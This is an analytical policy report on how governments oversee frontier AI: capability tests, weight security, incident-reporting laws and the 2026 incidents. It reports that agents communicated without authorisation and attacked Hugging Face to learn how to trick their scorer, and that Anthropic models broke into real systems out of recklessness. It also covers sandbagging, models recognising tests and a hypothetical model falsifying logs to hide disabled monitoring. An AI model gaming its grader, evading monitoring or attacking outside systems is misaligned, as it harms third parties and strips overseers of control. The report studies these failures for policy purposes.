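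Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its developers cannot correct. Whether this happens depends on the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and a test has to bring out behaviour that may be rare. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, AISI wrote to the Prime Minister on 29 November that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee them, and added that it remained "highly uncertain".

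Burnham responded with principles for international talks. Two days after the letter, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy with an instruction to patch within hours. The responses differed mainly because officials had a specific, tested measure for Zero Energy and none for loss of control, even though loss of control could do far more harm.

### When models recognise tests or outgrow them

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In a test of ability, it could fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A failure would therefore be weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability, though a success would still prove that the model has it.

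If half of the dangerous models that an evaluation would otherwise flag hid their abilities during testing, the evaluation would lose as much value as if developers concealed half of the flags. However, an honest developer might not know that a model had hidden its abilities.

Tests of behaviour are more easily distorted, because a model may act differently if it can tell a simulation from real work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but this result is less reassuring if Astra could tell that it was being tested.

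More realistic tests are harder to recognise as tests, but they carry their own risks. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

A test can also become too easy for new models. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The old flaws may have been easier to exploit, or the model may have learned about them in training. In either case, the original test can no longer distinguish GPT-6 Astra from a better model.

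A test that every new model passes cannot change a decision about any one of them, just as a compute threshold can't if every model exceeds it. Zero Energy, which took five months to build and has been used for one round, may already be close to that point for OpenAI's models. A legislature that wrote a specific test into law would probably need to amend the law within a year or so. An agency that can replace its tests would cope better, provided it runs the old and new versions side by side for a while. Otherwise officials can't tell whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder test.

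### Public and classified tests

Developers know best how to get good performance from a model, but they also profit from its release. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued for government testing on 12 October, telling Parliament that the government could not rely solely on the companies to assess the risks (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). AISI has more than 100 technical specialists for this work.

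The government's test of Astra agreed with OpenAI, which had already warned of the danger. This is some evidence that OpenAI's cyber ratings are honest, but the rating in this case was high, and a company has little to gain, apart from publicity, from exaggerating a danger that could delay its product. Officials with limited time should therefore check reassuring results first.

The US threshold for "covered frontier models" is based on a classified benchmark. Under the June executive order, agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

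A secret test should stay useful longer, because developers can't train on tasks they have never seen, deliberately or by accident. The agency can also include flaws that software makers have not yet fixed and copies of sensitive government systems, either of which would help attackers if published.

But banks and allied governments cannot use results they never see, developers cannot plan for a threshold they do not know, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same threshold to every company. Classification also makes mistakes harder to find. Readers of AISI's report know about the misconfigured router and can discount the result. If the classified benchmark had the same error, only people with clearance could correct for it.

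An agency could avoid much of this conflict by keeping the tasks secret but publishing the number of attempts, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the known flaws in the set-up. AISI published that kind of detail for Zero Energy, and the NCSC could base same-day advice on it.

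## Developers' descriptions of their own security

AISI's tests of the Astra models show what a thief could do with stolen weights, but not how likely a theft is, which depends on OpenAI's security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and distribute the unrestricted version widely.

A thief also avoids paying to train the model, which is most of its cost. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, notes that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens.

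Theft weakens any measure that works by limiting who can use a model. The export controls of June 2026 stopped foreigners from using Fable 5 through Anthropic, but they could not have stopped a foreign intelligence service that already had a copy. In the hypothetical release decision, delaying a flagged model made sense only if the delay averted more than about 28.5% of the loss. If a thief would cause the whole loss despite the delay, delaying no longer makes sense once the chance of theft exceeds about 71%. Below that threshold, better security makes the delay more valuable.

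### The RAND security levels

RAND ranks a developer's security by the strongest attacker the developer could probably stop. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, mostly from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal model weights.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop | Testing that RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Internal reviews |
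| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Continuous intrusion tests, some by an elite outside team with access to designs and code |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups, in most of their standard operations | Repeated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | An active search for unknown flaws, on top of all the other tests |

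Each of RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, includes the measures of the levels below it. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so an average score could hide a serious gap. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but not on the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

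The scale depends on what attackers can do, so a developer can drop a level without changing its defences. If amateurs gain access to a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, defences that kept them out in 2025 may no longer be enough. A claim to have reached a level therefore needs a recent date.

As of May 2025, developers had not published their security levels (SLs). That month, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on SL4, and that some were much further behind (Thiergart 2025, *Security*).

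More recent assessments are less specific. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that security varies across the industry and may not stop sophisticated attackers. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, apply the RAND scale to the techniques behind AI models, which are harder to protect than weights because they are also in researchers' heads. They think most leading developers might already take the basic measures. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does not assess how much companies spend protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it. None of these assessments tested a company's defences.

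### What laws and company frameworks reveal

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. New York's act has a similar requirement. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to specify which kinds of attackers they intend to withstand. Of the three, this requirement is closest to RAND's approach.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, points out that SB 53 sets no minimum standard and gives the state no systematic way to check compliance. A company can also drop a commitment by publishing a new framework. Illinois's independent audits will help with checking, but auditors will have little to test if a company's promises are vague.

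METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments on model weight security in 11 of 12 published frameworks. The exception was the framework from Naver, a South Korean company.

The wording of these promises varied widely across the 2025 frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, gives the most detailed comparison and grades all 12. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but did not describe them. For its most dangerous models, Meta promised to limit access to "a small number of experts". An official cannot tell whether that means 10 people or 200. The difference may matter because some of RAND's experts insisted that a company must cut the number of people with access to the low tens to protect its weights, though others thought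 this unnecessary or impractical.

Google DeepMind referred to RAND's security levels, which are defined outside the company. But a recommended level is a target, and an official would still need to know whether the company had reached it. According to the forum post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic described itself as "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal its weights. If most attackers are amateurs, a developer at SL1, RAND's lowest level, could say much the same.

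Stelling and colleagues used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each from 0 to 100%, and two other researchers checked the scores for consistency. The median overall score was 18%, and Anthropic scored highest at 34%.

Stelling and colleagues scored Amazon highest on security measures, at 74%, with nearly three pages of specifics. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, and xAI and Naver 0%. The order was different when they graded how clearly each company said what its security should achieve. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, scored 90%. Google DeepMind and Meta scored 75%, and OpenAI 10%. Meta had set clear goals but said little about how to meet them, while OpenAI had described some measures without saying clearly what they should achieve.

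Companies offered much less evidence that their measures worked. Amazon scored highest on this too, at 50%, while eight of the 12 scored 10% or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantive plans for outside verification, and each scored 25%.

These scores rate documents, as the researchers acknowledge, so a company with excellent security but a short framework would score badly. Some of the documents have also changed. Anthropic published a new version of its policy in February 2026, and by that summer the Future of Life Institute found that several companies had published fuller frameworks, though these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds or truly independent audits. The institute's panel of seven experts gave Anthropic's framework a B-minus and xAI's a D, but did not grade security separately.

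An official could therefore use the frameworks to identify the companies that say almost nothing about security, but not to judge reliably which of the others would be hardest to steal from.

### Figures that officials could use

A government could learn more from a few specific figures than from a general description. RAND's measures suggest several that a developer could report.

| Figure | What it would show | Decision it could change |
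|---|---|---|
| Number of people who can copy the weights, including those who could give themselves access | How many employees a spy could try to recruit | Whether to make a lower number a condition of a government contract |
| Date, scope and outcome of the last outside intrusion test | Whether skilled testers reached the weights | Whether to ask for a new test, or for a delay in scaling up until the company fixes the problem |
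| Time taken to detect the testers, and time they took to reach the weights | Whether staff could have stopped a real theft | Whether to offer threat intelligence or help with monitoring |
| Number of serious findings still open, and their age | Whether the company fixes known problems | Whether to set a deadline for repairs before an agency buys or renews |
| Number of sites and outside companies that hold copies | How many places need protection | Which data centres to help or inspect first |
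| Target security level and expected date | Whether security will be ready for the next model | Whether to ask the company to train the next model later |

Some of these figures are useful only in combination. If testers reached the weights on the third day and staff didn't notice the testers until the tenth, a real thief would have escaped, whereas staff who noticed on the second day might have stopped the theft. Detection that was fast enough against human attackers may be too slow against a model that can get through a hardened network in less than a day.

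When testers fail to breach a developer's security, the result needs the same caution as a model's failure in an evaluation. If they fail in three independent attempts, their true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Failure by a team with the skills of ordinary criminals also does not show that the developer would withstand a foreign intelligence service.

Companies could make the figures look better without improving their security, for instance by hiring weak testers or keeping them away from the most sensitive systems. A company that looked hard for weaknesses would also look worse on a simple count of open findings. Officials should therefore ask who the testers were and what instructions they had, and give more weight to how long serious findings stay open than to how many there are.

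A delay in scaling up is the hardest of these decisions for a government to impose, because officials outside the EU would generally need the company's agreement. Companies' promises have also become less dependable. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approaches a danger threshold.

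The target date could still be useful because RAND expects some measures at the highest security level to take years. If a company plans to finish a much more capable model in six months but will take two years to reach the necessary security level, officials can raise the problem before training starts.

### NSPM-11 and offers of help

Helping a company is easier than delaying it, and the US government has begun to organise such help. President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after his executive order on frontier models. The memorandum is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work quickly, but it also gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the Director of the National Security Agency until 3 October to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect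 the most advanced AI.

Under these partnerships, agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint intrusion exercises, help vet staff and strengthen the physical and cyber security of data centres. They may also offer the kind of technical support that defence contractors receive. Companies cannot easily get some of this help elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified threat intelligence, and RAND thinks reaching SL5 will probably require help from national security agencies.

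The memorandum's section on partnerships does not require companies to accept help or report on their security, so the agencies need some other way to find out which companies need help most. Suppose one developer has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen and another has a 2% chance. A theft from either causes a loss of 100. Help costs 4 per company and halves the chance of theft. If officials cannot tell the developers apart, they do best by helping both, and the total expected loss, including the cost of help, is 19. If reports let officials help only the less secure developer, the total falls to 16, so the reports are worth 3.

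Developers have more reason to be honest about a security weakness if the government is likely to respond with help rather than a penalty. A developer may still refuse that help because it does not want intelligence agencies inside its systems, and the developers with the worst security may be the least willing to accept it. A duty to report weaknesses would at least let officials know which developers to approach.

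Contracts give the government more leverage. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 calls for rigorous security testing of the AI that national security agencies adopt. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. An agency could ask for the figures in the table before buying a model, but this would not affect a developer that does not want the government's business.

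Others would go further. The Institute for Progress has published a proposal by researchers behind RAND's scale for a national "sprint" to reach SL5, the top level. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given level with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules. Officials would then need to verify the level, because a company could save a lot of money by exaggerating it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* offers a first set of requirements for SL5, which could give inspectors something more definite to check.

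### Whether security reports would help attackers

Developers can reasonably object that a detailed report would show attackers where to look. Even a single figure could help attackers, since a company that took weeks to detect its own security testers would be an attractive target. Filing the report confidentially reduces this danger but does not remove it, because attackers may target federal systems that collect sensitive details about models, as the Congressional Research Service warns.

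Outside reviewers create a similar risk. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that reviewers may learn about a company's security design, and that those who work for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. It recommends secure document systems, access controls and confidentiality agreements.

The danger depends heavily on what the report contains. Officials can use the number and age of serious findings to decide whether to offer help, without seeing a description of the flaws or a plan of the network. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefits and risks of each kind of disclosure separately and considers both public documents and private reports. The same approach would suit security. A company could publish its target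 security level and the date of its last outside test, and send the other figures to the government in confidence.

Secrecy is also a limited defence against the most capable attackers. At SL3 and above, RAND advises developers to assume that an attacker may have spent longer studying their systems than the people who built them did. Such an attacker would learn little from the number of unresolved security findings, but a less capable one might use it to choose which company to attack first.

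In the example with two developers, the reports are worth having unless they raise the developers' chances of theft by more than three percentage points in total. A short confidential filing seems unlikely to raise them that much, but a public list of unfixed security flaws easily could.

Inspection could reduce the risk further. Officials could read the sensitive documents at the company's offices and take away only their conclusions, leaving no detailed government file to steal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar role for independent auditors, who would verify companies' security claims through secure access to non-public information. Inspectors can also compare a company's figures with its access logs and test reports, which an official with only a written filing cannot do. They would need technical skills and a right of entry, which the state reporting laws do not provide.

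## Incident reports

Officials learn from incident reports about thefts and other failures that have already happened, whereas figures on a developer's security help them estimate the chance of a theft. Governments disagree about which failures a developer must report and how quickly.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" identically. It is any of four events:

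- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

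Only the last can happen without anyone suffering harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The act requires a report "without undue delay". Companies that signed the code of practice have two days to report an infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

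The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, has a much longer list. Developers would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce about a model's attempts to evade oversight or a credible attempt to steal its weights. They would also have to report some dangerous capabilities, such as substantial help with biological weapons, even if nobody had used them. Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in June, and two Democrats joined him in August, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*.

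The table applies these rules to three hypothetical events.

| Event | California | New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Signatories to the EU code | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, but nobody suffers an injury | Not reportable | Not reportable | 5 days | 7 days |
| During routine coding work, a model falsifies its logs to hide that it has disabled its monitoring. The developer concludes that a catastrophe is now materially more likely | 15 days | 72 hours | Probably not reportable | 7 days |
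| A user dies after following a model's mistaken medical advice | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | 10 days | Not reportable |

The five-day deadline for reporting stolen weights comes from the EU code, because the act's own definition requires harm. California's whistleblower chapter, which FindLaw reproduces, has a broader definition that includes thefts leading to property damage, but it does not govern what companies must report.

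### The dispute over California's definition

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

Arnold and Llerena think the law arguably did not apply. A hack that caused limited damage and no injuries does not easily demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, even though the models may have deceived OpenAI and the test was not designed to make them do so. They also object more broadly that the duty to report depends on whether a model deceived its developer, which the developer may need a full investigation to find out.

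California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks. A narrow duty is cheaper to comply with, but officials would learn little from a law that mostly covers events like a model contributing to 50 deaths, because they would probably hear about those anyway. Even OpenAI now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

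### One report's path through California's system

Suppose a developer discovers the falsified logs on 1 March 2027. CounselStack reproduces the section of the law that sets out the next steps, each of which involves a decision.

1. The developer decides whether the event is a critical safety incident. If it decides that it is not, the state may never find out, although employees and members of the public can also submit reports.
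2. The developer decides whether anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. If so, it has 24 hours to choose a suitable authority, such as the police, and tell it. That authority can respond under its own powers.
3. Otherwise, the developer has until 16 March to file through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer decides how much detail to add.
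4. The Office of Emergency Services must review the report and decide how serious it is. The section gives the office no power to demand more details or stop the model.
5. The office or the Attorney General decides whether to send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency. They must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The law sets no deadline for this decision.
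6. The recipient decides what to do. A federal agency could warn other developers, for example, and legislators could change the law. The Attorney General could sue if a large developer had reported late or broken its own safety framework.

In non-urgent cases, the report reaches someone who can act against the model only if the developer classifies the event as reportable and a state official forwards the report. New York's form will require the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so officials there may also have to ask for the details they need.

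The public cannot obtain the report through a public-records request, but each year the office must send the legislature and governor an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first summary is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The falsified logs would therefore first appear in the summary due ten months after their discovery, unless the office left them out for security reasons.

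California has not published how many reports it has received. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped from tests, but developers did not necessarily have to report them. The first summary may contain very few cases, or none.

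### What California did without a required report

The summer's incidents still prompted California's government to act. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). In November, the Attorney General sued OpenAI over the hack, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Two days later, the governor's office published recommendations that included wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

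Newsom's response is good evidence that news of an incident can trigger a government decision. It is weaker evidence that a confidential report can, because OpenAI had disclosed the hack publicly and Newsom was responding partly to public alarm. If the same facts had been reported confidentially, they might have led only to a phone call.

### When a late report is still useful

Incident reports reach officials during or after the harm. A developer that takes 30 days to notice a theft and then uses all 15 days that California allows for reporting will report the theft 45 days after it happened. Such a report can still improve a later decision in three situations.

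If a harm could happen again, an incident report can show officials what needs fixing before it does. A report on a failure that could happen only once would not be useful in this way.

The main reason to collect reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, is that other developers may have the same fault. Suppose five other companies use the same flawed software to isolate their models, and each has a 2% chance of a failure that would cost 100. Their total expected loss is 10. A warning that costs 1 and halves the risk would reduce that loss by 5, for a net benefit of 4, even though the original event did no damage.

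The damage may also be continuing when the incident is discovered. Suppose it is spread evenly over the 30 days after discovery, and officials can stop the rest as soon as they hear about the incident. If the developer waits until the last permitted day to report, officials can prevent at most 50% of the damage under California's 15-day deadline, 77% under the federal bill's seven days and 90% under New York's 72 hours. If all the damage occurs in the first hour, a report filed at any of these deadlines comes too late to prevent it.

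### Why a rising count can mislead

An official who sees two incident reports one year and six the next may conclude that AI has become three times as dangerous. But the number of reports depends on several things:

reports = amount of use × incidents per unit of use × share detected × share reported

An increase from two incident reports in one year to six in the next could reflect greater use of agents. If developers' agents worked for 100 million hours in the first year and 400 million in the second, the rate fell from 2 reports per 100 million hours to 1.5. Better monitoring could also explain the whole increase. If ten incidents occurred each year and a developer detected 20% of them in the first year and 60% in the second, it would report two and then six. Chance is another possible explanation, because if nothing had changed, eight reports would split at least this unevenly between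 the two years about 29% of the time.

The same problem affects reports of car crashes, drug reactions and chemical releases. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board says reporting rule is yielding lessons learned* describes an "all-time high" in U.S. reports of accidental chemical releases, but the total alone cannot show whether plants had more accidents or companies became better at reporting them.

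AI incidents are also hard to count. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, could count as one incident or 700. If California broadens its definition of an incident, the count will probably rise even if models become safer.

Officials could ask developers how many hours their agents worked for customers, how many they worked internally, and about any changes in monitoring. California's list of required details includes none of this. Without it, the number of incident reports is a poor basis for tightening or relaxing a rule, though one detailed report may still justify a warning.

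### Near misses and triage

An agency needs a way to triage incident reports, because some need attention the same day and others can wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list triage among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The earlier California study by Bommasani and colleagues recommended a system for reporting adverse events.

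The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends limiting compulsory reports to precisely defined incidents. The forum, whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, thinks voluntary channels are generally better for near misses. It worries that a broad duty would make serious reports harder to spot among trivial ones, and that companies would share less with each other if sharing could trigger a duty to report. Its members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The forum says these exchanges have led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples.

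Voluntary sharing among developers could spread a fix quickly, but it leaves officials dependent on what companies choose to tell them. When the forum published its proposal in May, it was still exploring how to include governments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington knows how often models have escaped at companies that did not disclose it. The voluntary approach would also spare the companies proposing it the extra paperwork.

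The concern about trivial reports is reasonable, but how much it matters depends on staffing. Suppose an agency receives 300 short notices a year, spends two hours on each and investigates one in 20 for another 40 hours. That takes 1,200 hours, less than one full-time employee's year. With 3,000 notices, the agency would need about seven people. The forum is right that a duty to report does not give an agency the ability to respond, so a legislature that widens the duty should also pay for the staff.

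Arnold and Llerena propose short reports for a wide range of events and fuller ones for the most serious. Developers would have to report the events most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, including unexpected events and security failures. Developers may disagree about what is unexpected, which is the inconsistency the forum fears, so Arnold and Llerena also want agencies to be able to refine the definition. An agency could then sort the reports by whether damage is continuing, whether other developers may have the same fault and whether something similar has happened before.

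The forum also warns that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have already found the cause. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring only a simple notice at first when a full report would interfere with fixing the problem. The federal bill similarly allows an initial report with incomplete facts and requires updates later.

The bill would make a near miss reportable if serious harm was reasonably likely and the developer avoided it only through something unrelated to its own safeguards, such as luck or a third party's actions. This would exclude most cases in which the safeguards worked. The weakness of this rule is that the developer judges whether its own safeguards prevented the harm.

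A rival federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports within 72 hours. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, three of the Act's four kinds of reportable incident require no harm, and one would probably cover any model that escapes from its test environment. That criterion would be much easier to apply than California's test for deception, but it would produce more reports of minor escapes.

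Companies may hesitate to report borderline events if a report could lead to a lawsuit or a shutdown. Moran's bill would prevent governments from using a report to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except for breaches of the reporting law itself. Officials could still use the report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. The bill leaves unclear whether they could use it to order a developer to withdraw a model, because the order could count as either risk prevention or regulation. If it counted as regulation, officials would have to establish the facts independently before they could act.

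## Evidence of misaligned model behaviour

Misaligned behaviour is a model's pursuit of something its developer did not intend, such as cheating on a task or attacking a company that nobody told it to attack. Evidence of misalignment shows what a model may do without being asked, while a capability test measures what it can do on request.

Researchers can provoke such behaviour in a laboratory by putting a model in a situation that encourages misbehaviour. They can repeat the test and change one detail at a time, but the model may detect that the situation is artificial. METR (2026) warned in its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that this could have weakened the company's alignment tests and that other misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic later found that an early version of the same model had broken into real systems in January 2026.

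Models can also misbehave during ordinary use by customers or the developer's own staff. This evidence is more informative about everyday risk, but the developer holds the records and mostly decides what to publish. In the most serious cases, a model harms people or organisations outside the company. The victims can then confirm what happened, but only after the damage has begun.

The main incidents of 2026 combined two of these kinds of evidence, because they began in laboratory tests and ended inside other companies' systems.

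### The attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. They had been taking a cybersecurity test with reduced safeguards and had attacked Hugging Face to find the answers. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal.

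A fuller account came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune (2026). Greenblatt (2026) summarises that analysis in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated without permission, and 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Trying to corrupt the measurement of their own work is more worrying than the search for answers that OpenAI had described in July.

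In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

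An internal team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that finding was. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

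Misbehaviour during training was therefore an early warning sign in this case. An official who had heard about it in late May would have had about six weeks to ask questions before the attack. No US state law required OpenAI to tell anyone about it at that point.

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. The company considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

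Anthropic changed its view six weeks later. On 9 September it disclosed the fourth incident, from January, and wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had said they believed. It now saw two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

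An experiment on Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, gives the best support for the new explanation. Researchers restarted the model from points partway through the incident and edited the evidence it saw. If it had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have stopped it. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

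The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, may understate how often the model attacks when it can, because it includes runs in which the model may never have had an opportunity to attack anyone. When Anthropic recreated a similar situation in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real company.

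Anthropic's pre-release checks had not indicated misalignment this severe. One of its new monitors would not have caught the Mythos 5 incident either, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to also conclude that nothing was real.

The British government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

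### The developers' pauses

The developers reacted before governments did. OpenAI shut down the research model behind most of the attack. In August it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold late that month. Anthropic temporarily stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

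OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting both training and evaluation of its most capable models. In November, the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited internet access. The second pause began less than four weeks after OpenAI publicly described its stronger controls. Officials should therefore give more weight to a record of whether safeguards have held than to a description of new ones.

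No government is publicly known to have ordered any of these pauses.

### What governments did

The White House's main response came on 29 September, when President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Three of the signatories, including Meta, had disclosed such incidents.

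The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

Congress had also been looking for a response. In early September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a bill, according to Semafor. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on another, which Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*) presented as unusual cooperation between the parties. One draft under negotiation would have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By the day of the accord, the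 bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

By 1 October, a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. He promised to keep pushing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). A single senator can stop a bill that its sponsor tries to pass without a formal vote, so the objection does not show how the whole Senate would have voted.

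The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed on some with a federal task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company promised.

| What the company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
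| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
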